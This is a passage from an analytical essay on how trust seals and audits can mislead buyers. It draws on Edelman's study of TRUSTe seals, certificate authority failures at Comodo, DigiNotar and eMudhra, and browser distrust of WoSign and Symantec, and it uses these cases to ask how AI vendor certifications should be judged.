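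Experience can correct a first impression only if users notice the tool's errors. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note may never learn that it left out an allergy, so the early drop in vigilance could last much longer with that kind of tool.

Trust ratings may also miss effects on behavior. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examined automated investment advisers whose software came with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof didn't change how much people said they trusted the adviser, but it changed how they invested. The paper describes earlier evidence on labels as mixed, which is still a fair summary.

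### What people think the seal covers

None of these experiments tested whether participants believed the certifier had checked something it hadn't. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that they included no manipulation check, a question to show whether participants had understood the label as intended.

The closest evidence comes from 12 interviews with laypeople that Scharowski and colleagues held before their survey. The Digital Trust Label groups 35 criteria into four categories, and the interviewers asked whether each category covered what people had expected from its name.

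| Category | What it includes, for example | Interviewees who had expected this |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encrypting data in transit | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | Taking responsibility for managing data | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | Keeping the service running | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | Treating users equally, with no price discrimination based on their data | 2 of 12 |

The 302 survey participants rated the importance of "fair user interaction" at 81 out of 100 on average. If they understood the phrase no better than the interviewees did, many of them valued the label for something it doesn't cover. "Reliability" can also be misread, since a service can run without interruption and still give wrong answers. One interviewee wanted the label to cover how often the AI was right, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

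Others evidently wanted the label even though they knew it had gaps. In the survey, 81 percent preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns. So at least a quarter preferred the label without agreeing that it addressed their concerns. These people were not over-reading the label, much like the procurement manager who collects certificates without believing too much about them.

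*Beyond Black Boxes* contains a hint in the other direction. The label raised the average score on the paper's scale for goodwill and integrity by almost a full point, and one of the six statements on that scale is "MyJob cares about my well-being". MyJob is a program for sorting job applications, and no certifier could have established that it cares about anyone. However, most of the rise may have come from the other five statements.

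The remaining evidence is thinner. Wischnewski and colleagues report that participants wanted verification most but understood verification seals least. One interviewee in the interview study *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label that describes a model's performance. A single trust rating blurs the two. *Explained or Certified* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) examined how seals and explanations influence users' understanding and trust. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* reports that one in three people in a British survey were fooled by trust marks that Amtivo had invented. Amtivo sells certification and gains from worry about fakes, but the finding fits Pfeuffer's.

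There is decent evidence that seals often raise trust in AI, at least before people use it, but almost none on how often people read too much into them. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show people a certificate with its scope statement, then ask which of ten claims the certifier had checked, half of them outside the scope. They could also give participants a task that the certificate doesn't cover and measure whether they check the AI's work less carefully.

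### Edelman's study of TRUSTe

A buyer who ignores a certification's scope can still do well if certified firms are better than the rest. Web shoppers who trusted the browser padlock benefited from such a pattern for a while. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the pattern held for TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, and found that the sites it certified were worse than uncertified ones.

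An AI safety seal that is easy to get may attract the firms that most need a better reputation. Economists call this problem adverse selection. When one side of a market knows something the other can't see, an offer may attract the wrong people, as when bad drivers buy more car insurance.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor to measure trustworthiness independently of TRUSTe, and sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results to TRUSTe's member list for about half a million popular sites.

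| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Total | 924 | 528,457 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

In the same counts, 874 of the 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17 percent) had a seal, compared with 50 of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38 percent). An untrustworthy site was therefore 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to display the seal. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 across all sites and about 17 to 1 among sites with the seal. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but a careful visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

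One objection is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

A more basic difficulty is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, and its rules did not limit the programs a site offered or how much email it sent. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* quotes a commenter who reported that company officials said TRUSTe did not handle cases involving software applications. The commenter could not find this exception on TRUSTe's site. So a site could install spyware on visitors' computers without breaching the terms of its seal. Edelman answers in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that if SiteAdvisor calls a site bad news and TRUSTe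 gives it a seal, most users will side with SiteAdvisor.

That answer is fair to users, who presumably wanted to avoid spyware whatever the seal covered. But it means the study tests what happens to people who read too much into the seal, not how well TRUSTe applied its own rules. Those people did worse than if they had ignored the seal.

TRUSTe also showed signs of lax enforcement. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments.

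Edelman also looked at BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal that examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, or 1 percent, were untrustworthy. But if the seal had made no difference, the expected number was about seven, and chance alone would produce three or fewer roughly 7 percent of the time. When Edelman restricted the comparison to complicated sites, the estimate was unfavorable to BBBOnLine, though again not statistically significant. The data are consistent with the idea that a strict seal works but don't establish it.

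### How a seal can lower the odds

Whether a seal is good news depends on how often sound and unsound firms hold it:

odds after seeing the seal = odds before × (share of sound firms with the seal ÷ share of unsound firms with the seal).

Each share depends on how many firms apply and how many applicants pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market has 1,000 AI vendors, of which 800 are sound. A buyer who picks a vendor at random has an 80 percent chance of getting a sound one. The table compares two seals.

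| | Lax seal, sound vendors | Lax seal, unsound vendors | Strict seal, sound vendors | Strict seal, unsound vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the market | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Apply | 160 (20%) | 120 (60%) | 240 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Pass | 152 (95%) | 108 (90%) | 216 (90%) | 6 (30%) |

Of the 260 vendors with the lax seal, 152 (58 percent) are sound, so a buyer would do better to choose a vendor at random. Of the 222 with the strict seal, 216 (97 percent) are sound. Sound applicants pass the lax certifier's review slightly more often than unsound ones, but unsound vendors are more likely to apply because they gain a lot from the seal, while sound vendors with a good name hardly need it. The strict seal deters most unsound vendors because they would have to repair their product or risk paying for a failure.

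The difficulty of passing matters here because it is greater for a bad firm than for a good one. A high fee doesn't separate firms this way. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, so price can't explain much of the difference between the two seals.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion in a blog post, saying that its standards were strict, that on average 12 percent of applicants failed, and that every site had to make changes before it was certified. Those claims could all be true even if Edelman's figures are right. If the 924 certified sites were the 88 percent that passed, about 126 others failed. If all of those were untrustworthy, then 176 of the 1,050 applicants were untrustworthy, or 17 percent. TRUSTe's screening would have cut that to 5.4 percent, which is still twice the rate among sites that never had a seal. Buyers therefore learn little from a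 certifier's rejection rate unless they also know what sort of firm applies.

Edelman suggests that people can keep believing in a seal like this, and firms can keep paying for it, if some users are naive or learn slowly, because the good reputation of the first members protects those who join later. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later data. By January 2006 the list had grown to 1,554 sites, of which 3.4 percent were untrustworthy. Edelman had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour in between, so the trend is only suggestive. Meanwhile BBBOnLine, which had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates, closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

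### Whether AI vendors follow the same pattern

Users often can't check AI systems for hidden defects, which is the basic condition for adverse selection. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes this point by applying the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, to AI systems that look highly accurate but may still have defects. AI certificates are also mostly voluntary, and the applicant pays for them.

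Well-known companies among the early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certification offer little reassurance, since Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal. A clean record so far wouldn't offer much either, because both standards are young and, on Edelman's account, untrustworthy firms seek a seal only after it has earned a good reputation.

Corporate buyers may weaken the effect, however. If most of them demand a certificate, sound vendors can't rely on their reputation and have to apply too. In the example above, if all 1,000 vendors applied for the lax seal, 81 percent of its holders would be sound. The seal would no longer mislead buyers, but a vendor that held it would be barely more likely to be sound than one picked at random.

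Adverse selection seems a greater danger for ISO/IEC 42001 than for AIUC-1, at least for buyers who treat the ISO certificate as evidence about a product. An unsound vendor should find it easier to write the policies an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks for than to pass AIUC-1's adversarial tests, particularly as the vendor drafts the scope of its own ISO certificate. This is a guess based on how the two schemes work, because there seems to be no study of AI vendors comparable to Edelman's.

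A study comparing certified and uncertified AI products would need a dated list of certified products, and the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of AIUC-1 certificates is a start. It would also need to run the same outside tests on certified and uncertified products of similar complexity. Public customer-service agents would suit this because a researcher could send all of them the same hostile messages, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites by filling in every form. If 10 percent of uncertified agents failed and 20 percent of certified ones did, the study would need about 200 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

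Counting reported incidents would take less work but could easily mislead, since a vendor with good monitoring and an honest incident policy will report more failures than one that never looks. Researchers would also want to test the same agents before and after certification, and to know who failed or withdrew, so that they could tell whether a seal makes vendors better or only attracts good ones. A buyer may not care about the difference, but a regulator considering making the seal compulsory should, because a seal that only attracts good vendors wouldn't improve the bad ones.

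## When the certifier fails and its audit does not show it

A visitor who relies on a website's certificate also relies on the certificate authority (CA) that signed it. Browser makers require each CA to hire an outside auditor every year. Many of these auditors are accountants who use WebTrust, a set of criteria for CAs maintained by CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' organisation. The visitor therefore depends on at least three statements, each with its own scope.

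| Who makes the statement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The CA, in a website's certificate | An applicant's control of a domain name | Whether the CA's own keys and systems are secure |
| The auditor, in a WebTrust report | The CA management's account of its own controls, for a stated date or period | Anything the auditor didn't test, and anything that happened later |
| The browser maker, by accepting the CA's root certificate | The CA's place in the trust store | Whatever the browser maker and the auditor both missed |

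An error at any of these levels reaches the visitor as a page that loads normally.

### Comodo's resellers, 2011

In 2011 Comodo let resellers confirm that a customer controlled a domain. That March an attacker broke into reseller accounts and used them to request nine certificates, which Comodo's system signed without checking domain control itself. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* lists six of the names on the certificates, including Google's mail site and the login pages of Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft's Live service. The attacker did not need Comodo's private keys, because Comodo produced the signatures.

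Comodo had already been warned in 2008, when Eddy Nigg, founder of the rival CA StartCom, found that a Comodo reseller called Certstar was not checking domain control at all. Nigg obtained a certificate for www.mozilla.com through Certstar. After the 2011 attack, Comodo stopped relying on resellers for this check, but other CAs, including Symantec, continued to rely on them.

An auditor can examine a certificate authority (CA) carefully without examining its resellers. Deloitte's *Independent Assurance Report* on the CA Entrust (2025) covers customer authentication only "for the registration activities performed by Entrust". That limit makes no difference at Entrust, which uses no outside registration firms. At a CA that delegates most of its checks, a favourable opinion with the same wording would not cover the delegated checks, which are what failed at Comodo.

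### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that made most of its money from the Dutch government and had issued only about 700 certificates to the general public. A contributor who signed as Peter compiled the published accounts of its collapse for a cryptography mailing list.

Intruders got into DigiNotar's network around June 2011. According to SSLMate, they exploited outdated software on a public web server, and the network was so poorly segmented that they could take over every critical system. They issued 283 false certificates on 10 July and 124 on 18 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and tried to revoke the certificates, but an outside investigator could not find the revocations. Another 124 false certificates followed, bringing the known total to 531.

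One of the fraudulent DigiNotar certificates was valid for any site under google.com. Somebody able to redirect Iranian internet traffic used it to intercept what people sent to Google. Most browsers showed no warning because they trusted DigiNotar. Chrome did, because Google had built into it a list of the certificates to expect from Google's own sites. Iranian Chrome users reported the warnings at the end of August, nearly six weeks after DigiNotar had discovered the break-in, which it had not disclosed.

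The interception affected up to 300,000 people. Few of them can have dealt with DigiNotar, because only 29 of the million most popular websites, all in the Netherlands, used its certificates.

PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar met a European standard for certificate authorities, although by Peter's account various groups of hackers had been getting into DigiNotar's systems for more than two years. Such an audit deals largely with policies, procedures and records, so the auditors could have done it properly without ever trying to break in.

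After the breach, DigiNotar told the Dutch government that it had the situation under control, and an audit by GovCERT, the government's computer emergency team, supported the claim. The security company Fox-IT then examined DigiNotar and concluded that the problem remained, and more false certificates came to light. GovCERT's mistake is more troubling than the earlier auditors' because GovCERT knew that intruders had been inside and had no fee at stake.

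After an all-night crisis meeting, the government stopped using DigiNotar's certificates. Government users had to replace 58,000 certificates, and the government asked browser makers to delay any action because of the disruption. Vasco, DigiNotar's parent company, soon wound it up. A later study of revocations suggested that as many as 14 commercial CAs had been compromised. Peter found no evidence that any of them had told the people who relied on their certificates.

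### eMudhra, 2026

eMudhra, a digital identity company in Bengaluru, sought Mozilla's trust in 2018. Mithun MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*, recounts that it pointed to its work for the Indian tax authorities and the army. Those contracts may have been evidence of competence in general, but they could not show how carefully its staff would make a particular key seven years later.

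In April 2025 the certificate authority eMudhra held a key ceremony, a scripted event for creating its private keys. Each key should have been a random number of up to 116 digits. Helme (2026) reports in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that the private keys for eight intermediate certificates were whole numbers below 256, including 4, 56 and 115.

The mathematics leaves no room for keys this small. In the type of cryptography eMudhra used, the public key is

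Q = dG,

where d is the private number and G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone knows. Calculating Q from d is quick. Working back from Q to d is normally beyond any computer, because d could be any of about 2³⁸⁴ numbers. When d is below 256, an attacker only has to calculate G, 2G, 3G and so on up to 255G, and see which result matches the public key in the certificate. Helme recovered all eight private keys on a laptop in less than a second. Geller (2026), in *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*, puts the keys' randomness at between three and eight bits, where a sound key has hundreds.

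Anyone who did this calculation could sign a certificate for any website. A researcher called Wayne found the flaw and proved it by signing a short message with each of the eight keys, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). The browser makers acted quickly. The times below come from that page, Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), and Dennis Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, written on Mozilla's behalf.

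| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th, 18:05 UTC | Google receives the report |
| 17th, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17th, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the eight certificates in Firefox |
| 17th | Google blocks them in Chrome, with no need for users to update or restart |
| 19th | Apple blocks them; makers of other software learn of the problem |
| 20th | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla removes the root certificate behind them from its list |

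Software other than browsers was slower to fix. Many programs carry their own copy of a trust store and never check whether a CA has revoked a certificate, so each needs an update. Updates came out within days for several Linux systems and the programming tools Go, Node.js and certifi, while those for FreeBSD and Bun were still pending. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype said that most organisations have no inventory of where their trust stores are (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). The eight certificates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a forgotten device could accept forgeries for years.

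Removing eMudhra's root may not protect such a device either. Sectigo, formerly Comodo CA, had also signed certificates for some of eMudhra's intermediates, which gave a forged certificate another path to a trusted root. People who had never trusted eMudhra could have depended on it through Sectigo.

It is unclear whether anyone exploited the keys. The major browsers accept only website certificates that appear in public logs, and the logs contained none from these intermediates, so users of those browsers were probably safe. There is no similar evidence that users of software that doesn't check the logs were safe.

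eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours of confirming the flaw and maintains that nobody broke into its systems. On 22 October it announced that it would stop issuing website certificates altogether. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reports that its chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed rising compliance costs, free competitors and attention on social media "out of proportion" to the unit's importance. Website certificates brought in 1 percent of the company's revenue, yet its shares fell 40 percent in two days. Investors evidently took a failure in one small unit as evidence about a whole company that sells trust.

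Customers with good certificates were affected too. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of the incident, links to complaints about two Indian government sites that would no longer load. In November, revocations spread to eight more of the company's CAs and Microsoft withdrew its trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

### The audits that eMudhra passed

eMudhra says the flaw lasted 18 months and went undetected through two independent audits. Greig's article does not identify the audits. Since CAs need an audit every year, one probably covered the April 2025 ceremony and the other covered the following year.

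eMudhra attributes the problem to a flaw in one step of the ceremony procedure. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) adds that an error in a script created weak keys alongside the intended ones. eMudhra then published the certificates for the weak set. If this is right, an auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure could have found that they had, because the fault was in the procedure itself.

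An auditor may also not have been present when a key was created. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum's rules required an auditor to witness the creation of a root key or review a recording of it. The rules only recommended a witness for intermediate keys that a CA created for its own use.

Hardly anybody would think to test whether a CA's private key is the number 4, because the special hardware that CAs use for their keys is supposed to make such keys impossible. But the auditors could have compared the public keys in the ceremony's records with those in the published certificates, which might have exposed the extra set.

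There may have been a clue within weeks. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published lists of revoked certificates whose signatures didn't verify. Sectigo noticed and sent a warning on 3 June, which eMudhra's email system quarantined, and then another on 5 June. Mozilla's record of that incident lists the cause as an "incorrect key configuration", and eMudhra fixed it by reissuing the lists with the appropriate keys. Signatures fail this way when a company signs with one key but has published another. Mozilla's 2026 record cross-references the incident, but that doesn't prove the weak keys caused it. eMudhra has promised a full analysis of why its controls failed, which should settle whether they did.

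The rules did expose a much smaller lapse that spring. As naveen.ml reported in *eMudhra: Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates In CCADB*, the company created a CA certificate on 30 April 2025 and listed it in the industry's shared database on 9 May, two days after the deadline. It is not clear whether this certificate was one of the eight. Anyone can check whether a deadline was met, so eMudhra had to explain the delay in 2025. Nobody noticed until the following year that a laptop could guess some of the keys.

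### The hijack of three country-code domains

A certificate can also reach a criminal when the certificate authority and its auditor both did their work. On 8 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* that attackers had hijacked three country-code domains (endings that belong to a country or territory, such as Germany's .de). According to Google, the attackers had obtained certificates for major services.

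Whoever controls a country's top-level domain can control the DNS responses for every name under it. When a certificate authority (CA) asks for proof of control over one of those names, a hijacker can add the CA's random value to DNS and pass the check. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to look up the value from several points on the network, but this doesn't help in such a hijack because every lookup returns the attacker's response.

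If the attackers obtained their certificates like this, "counterfeit" is slightly the wrong word, because they did control the name when the CA checked. The rightful owner had lost control of it, and the CA had no way to know. This differs from DigiNotar, where nobody had checked anything, and from the look-alike Bibox address, whose owner had registered it legitimately. An auditor who reviewed the CA's conduct would rightly find nothing wrong, even though visitors would still be giving their passwords to the attackers.

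### What WebTrust auditors examine

Auditors are seldom credited with finding these failures. SSLMate's timeline describes 20 cases from 2008 to 2018. Outsiders, mostly independent researchers, discovered 14 of them, and one certificate authority, GoDaddy, found a flaw through its own internal audit. SSLMate doesn't say who discovered the other five, and it credits none of the 20 to an outside auditor. In one case, a formal security audit of the method Let's Encrypt would use to issue certificates missed a flaw that SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, found before the service opened.

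That count makes auditors look worse than they probably are. When an auditor finds a weakness and the CA quietly fixes it, no one adds it to a list of failures. SSLMate also sells a service that watches for wrongful certificates, and Ayer discovered four of the 20 cases. Still, the reports help explain why auditors can miss so much.

Digital Age Strategies' *Independent Assurance Report* (2024) concerns ten root keys that eMudhra generated in Bengaluru on 8 February 2024. The auditors compared the script for the key generation ceremony with industry practice, tested the controls that protected the keys, and watched in person as staff carried out the steps. A week later they gave a favourable opinion on management's assertion, which an eMudhra director had signed the day before. They found it "fairly stated, in all material respects" under a single WebTrust criterion.

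This was fairly deep work for its subject, since someone watched in person. But none of the procedures in the report directly tests whether the finished keys are hard to guess. The auditors relied on the script, the secure room, the trusted staff and the approved hardware to produce good keys, which would normally be reasonable. They also said they offered no opinion on the quality of eMudhra's other services or their suitability "for any customer's intended purpose".

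The report does not cover the keys that failed, which eMudhra made 14 months later. A hurried reader could easily think it does, because one of the ten roots in the report is "emSign Root TLS CA - G3" and the root that Mozilla removed in 2026 is "emSign Root CA - G3". A customer looking for reassurance in eMudhra's audits might have found a genuine and favourable report on a root with almost the same name.

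Deloitte's report on Entrust is broader and covers a period, from 1 March to 17 September 2025. Deloitte is unusually open about what it could not test. It states that it could not evaluate whether the controls over creating CA keys and issuing certificates to subordinate CAs worked, because Entrust did neither during that period.

Entrust's management nevertheless lists "CA Key Generation" among the controls in its statement, and Deloitte concluded without reservation that the statement is fairly stated. Both documents are accurate when read together. But someone who turns straight to the opinion, as most busy people would, will not learn that key generation, the activity that ruined eMudhra's certificate business, went untested at Entrust.

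The report also covers only the ten CAs in its appendix. These operate under Entrust's rules for "private trust" certificates, which organisations use on their own systems. The report does not cover the website certificates that the public relies on, a business in which browsers had already restricted Entrust. A company with such a report may still display the WebTrust seal. Deloitte calls the seal a "symbolic representation of the contents of this report" and warns against treating it as additional assurance.

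### Who pays the assessor of an AI system

The companies in both reports hired the auditors who judged them. AI vendors generally hire their own assessors too, and can switch to another if one proves difficult. Assessors may therefore go easy on clients to keep them.

Some of the best evidence on unreliable audits comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues sent other people to repeat the measurements and found that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The factories' auditors had reported that 7 percent did.

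Assessors of AI may behave better than that. A large accounting firm has a reputation to lose, and both WebTrust auditors say they follow their profession's rules on independence. But those rules allow the client to pay the auditor, and a vendor that wants an easy examination can look for a less cautious firm. The startup AIUC, which coaches applicants before it tests them, has closer ties to its clients than either auditor does.

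eMudhra's response to its own failure followed the usual pattern. It appointed KPMG as an "independent external reviewer", according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). That is better than asking the auditors who missed the keys to review their own work. But the company under review again chose its reviewer, and the value of the result will depend on what eMudhra asked KPMG to examine.

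Auditors' financial incentives alone don't explain the failures in web certification. Nothing in the accounts of DigiNotar or eMudhra indicates that an auditor softened a finding to please the client, and an honest auditor with the wrong criteria could have passed both. So a buyer who finds an assessor with no stake in the outcome still has to ask what the assessor checked.

### Who designs the controls

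The client also writes many of the rules that the auditor checks it against. eMudhra wrote its own ceremony script, just as a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets its own limits for acceptable risk. The auditor may review whether the script or limits are well designed, but it is easier to confirm that people followed them.

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's note-taking tool must test it on 500 recorded consultations before every release, and must not release it if more than five of the resulting notes contain an invented drug. A program compares the notes with the recordings, but a bug makes it count any note it cannot read as correct. When the tool's layout changes, the program can no longer read most of the notes, so it reports almost no errors.

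An auditor picks ten releases at random and finds ten signed test reports, all well within the limit. The auditor concludes that the control worked, and nobody has lied or skipped a step. The auditor could find the fault only by reading some of the notes, or by giving the program a note with a planted mistake and checking whether it detects the mistake. Either test might take an afternoon, but an auditor who has agreed only to check that the supplier follows its procedure has no particular reason to run either.

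When a certificate authority (CA) checks a hijacked domain, it relies on a directory that the attacker controls. An assessor of an AI agent may depend on the vendor in a similar way. If the vendor supplies the connection used for testing, the assessor has to trust that customers will get the same agent with the same settings. Most vendors are presumably honest, but if one were not, the assessor might see nothing unusual.

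### What an unqualified opinion leaves out

An auditor gives an unqualified opinion, which buyers often call a clean report, after finding nothing serious enough to require a reservation. The limits that Deloitte set out for Entrust have close equivalents in AI, and they can all apply even when the opinion is clean.

| Limit in the Entrust report | The equivalent for a buyer of AI |
|---|---|
| Some controls never came into use, so Deloitte could not evaluate them | The vendor has a plan for shutting down a harmful agent but has never had to use it |
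| Deloitte did not examine controls at the relying parties' own sites | The assessor did not examine the buyer's settings, permissions or staff training |
| Later changes may make the conclusions invalid | The vendor has switched to a new model since the audit |
| Deloitte gives no view on whether a service suits a customer's purpose | Nobody has tested the agent on the buyer's own task |

Controls that have never been used matter especially in AI, because the ones a buyer cares about most are often for emergencies. A young vendor may never have withdrawn a model or told customers about a dangerous fault. The auditor can read the plan for doing so and confirm that a manager approved it. A rehearsal would be better evidence, with the vendor having to shut down a test copy of the agent within an agreed time, but the buyer can't assume that one took place.

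Errors in an AI audit may also stay hidden for longer than eMudhra's did. eMudhra's certificates were public, so anyone who thought of the right test could have run it, yet the weak keys lasted 18 months. An AI vendor's test records and scripts are usually private. Outsiders can send hostile messages to a customer-service agent and may find a weakness that the assessor missed. But if a company uses a tool internally to rank job applicants, outsiders can't test it, and neither can the applicants it rejects.

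## How browsers withdraw trust from a certifier

When an auditor misses a fault at a certificate authority (CA), a browser maker can still refuse the CA's certificates. This sanction, called distrust, can end a CA's business, because few websites will pay for a certificate that triggers a warning in Chrome. Each browser maker decides through its root program, the team and rules that determine which CAs its software accepts. Google and Mozilla debate many of these decisions in public. Google noted in 2017 that Microsoft and Apple did not announce such changes before making them, so most of what outsiders know about distrust comes from Google and Mozilla.

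Google and Mozilla blocked eMudhra's guessable keys within hours. In most cases, though, a certificate authority has broken rules but its keys still seem safe, and the two companies take months to withdraw trust.

### From an incident report to a cut-off date

A case usually starts with an incident report. Google requires a certificate authority (CA) that breaks a rule to publish one on Bugzilla, Mozilla's fault tracker, even if the CA thinks the breach did no harm. Anyone can read the report and ask questions. The industry's rules may also require the CA to revoke the faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. If it misses the deadline, it must file a second report about the delay.

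In August 2026, Google's root program told SECOM, a Japanese certificate authority (CA), that one of its new certificates had extended Chrome's trust to another organisation's CAs without Google's approval. According to SECOM (2026), Google asked for a notification form and a public incident report, and SECOM's staff met about it three days later. Most such cases do not go beyond this stage.

The root program looks for a pattern across a CA's reports. Google's *CABF F2F 62 Chrome Browser Update* (2024), a set of slides for the CA/Browser Forum, lists the four factors that matter most: whether the CA understands the root cause, commits to a convincing fix with dates, and has kept its earlier promises, and how badly the incident affected security. If the pattern is bad enough, the root program chooses a sanction and usually a cut-off date, after which the browser will not accept new certificates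 from that CA.

Google requires a CA's value to users to exceed the risk of keeping it. It judges value mainly by use, which means whether the CA is actively issuing website certificates, whether those certificates appear across the internet, and whether Chrome relies on them. The policy gives no formula for weighing value against risk and sets no number of incidents that leads to removal. A CA with few certificates therefore has a much weaker defence when it makes mistakes than a very large one does.

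### WoSign and StartCom, 2016

WoSign, a Chinese CA, offered free certificates. In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger found that the free service let people add any domain name to an order after WoSign had checked the first one. Schrauger controlled only a personal page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but obtained a certificate for github.com itself. WoSign revoked the certificate the next day. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, the company did not investigate further and took two months to fix the fault.

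GitHub told Google about the certificate on 17 August 2016, according to Google's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016). A week later, Markham described three incidents on Mozilla's public mailing list and invited comments (*Incidents involving the CA WoSign*, 2016).

More seriously, the investigators soon found that WoSign had backdated certificates. CAs had to stop using SHA-1, an ageing method of condensing a certificate's contents before signing them, on 1 January 2016. WoSign kept using it in January and put December dates on the certificates, which would get them past browsers' blocks. Mozilla could prove this for three of them because each contained a timestamp from a public certificate log, which a CA has to insert before it signs. One had a start date of 20 December but a timestamp of 18 January. In all, 62 suspicious certificates had start dates that fell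 on Sunday 20 December in China, when WoSign's staff would not normally have been at work.

WoSign had also bought StartCom without telling Mozilla. StartCom was the Israeli CA whose founder had exposed Comodo's careless reseller in 2008. Both companies denied the purchase, but a Hebrew-speaking lawyer consulted by Mozilla confirmed that the Israeli company authorities considered it complete as of 1 November 2015. In September 2016, WoSign announced that it had "made an equity investment" in StartCom, although it owned the whole company.

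Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office had audited WoSign, but the audit did not mention the faults in WoSign's domain checks. WoSign's Richard Wang said on the mailing list that the problem was "too technical" for most auditors to find. Ryan Sleevi of Google pointed out that WoSign's managers had told the auditors they believed the company complied, when they already knew of breaches. Mozilla agreed that a CA must disclose its faults rather than wait for an auditor to find them. But WoSign had also broken simpler rules in most or all of its certificates, and Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of those breaches.

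Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Mozilla would no longer accept audits from the office that had audited WoSign. Any other certificate authority that used that office would need a different auditor to stay in Firefox, which gave the office's other clients a reason to care about its work on WoSign.

Mozilla and Google decided that Firefox and Chrome would reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016, a cutoff nine weeks after GitHub's report. Google announced its decision ten days after the cutoff, so the next versions of Chrome would refuse any certificate bought in between. Mozilla allowed WoSign to reapply with new roots, but not before June 2017.

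### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec, an American security company, had bought some of the oldest CAs. In January 2015 it accounted for more than 30 percent of all valid website certificates, by Google's estimate.

Symantec first got into trouble in 2015 over test certificates. Since 2009, its staff had been issuing them for domains that belonged to others, including Google, without asking the owners. Symantec dismissed three employees. Google responded by requiring Symantec to put every new certificate in the public logs from June 2016, as Ayer describes in *What Will Happen to WoSign?*

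In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's mailing list reported more bad certificates, which the Korean company CrossCert had issued in Symantec's name without proper checks. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* puts confirmed cases at 127, while Google wrote that the problem had grown to "at least 30,000 certificates". The larger figure seems to be roughly everything CrossCert and three similar partners had issued. Nobody could be sure these companies had checked their applicants properly, but most of the 30,000 certificates may have been accurate.

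Symantec had supervised its partners mainly by reading their audit reports, which it misread. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, so the audit left out some of the Symantec roots under which CrossCert could issue certificates. The audit of another partner, Certisur, did not cover the CA/Browser Forum's rules for website certificates. Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor. Symantec's compliance department missed most of these problems until 2016, and missed the gap in CrossCert's audit until 2017. Since a company whose business was selling certificates took its partners' reports to cover more than they did for years, a hospital's purchasing committee could easily make the same mistake.

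Symantec's certificates made up nearly a third of the web's total, so Google could hardly block them all overnight. In March 2017 it proposed cutting the maximum lifetime Chrome would accept for a Symantec certificate from 33 months to nine, over six versions of the browser. It also wanted Chrome to stop showing the site owner's company name for Symantec's EV certificates for at least a year. Developers complained that site owners wouldn't be able to work out when they had to act.

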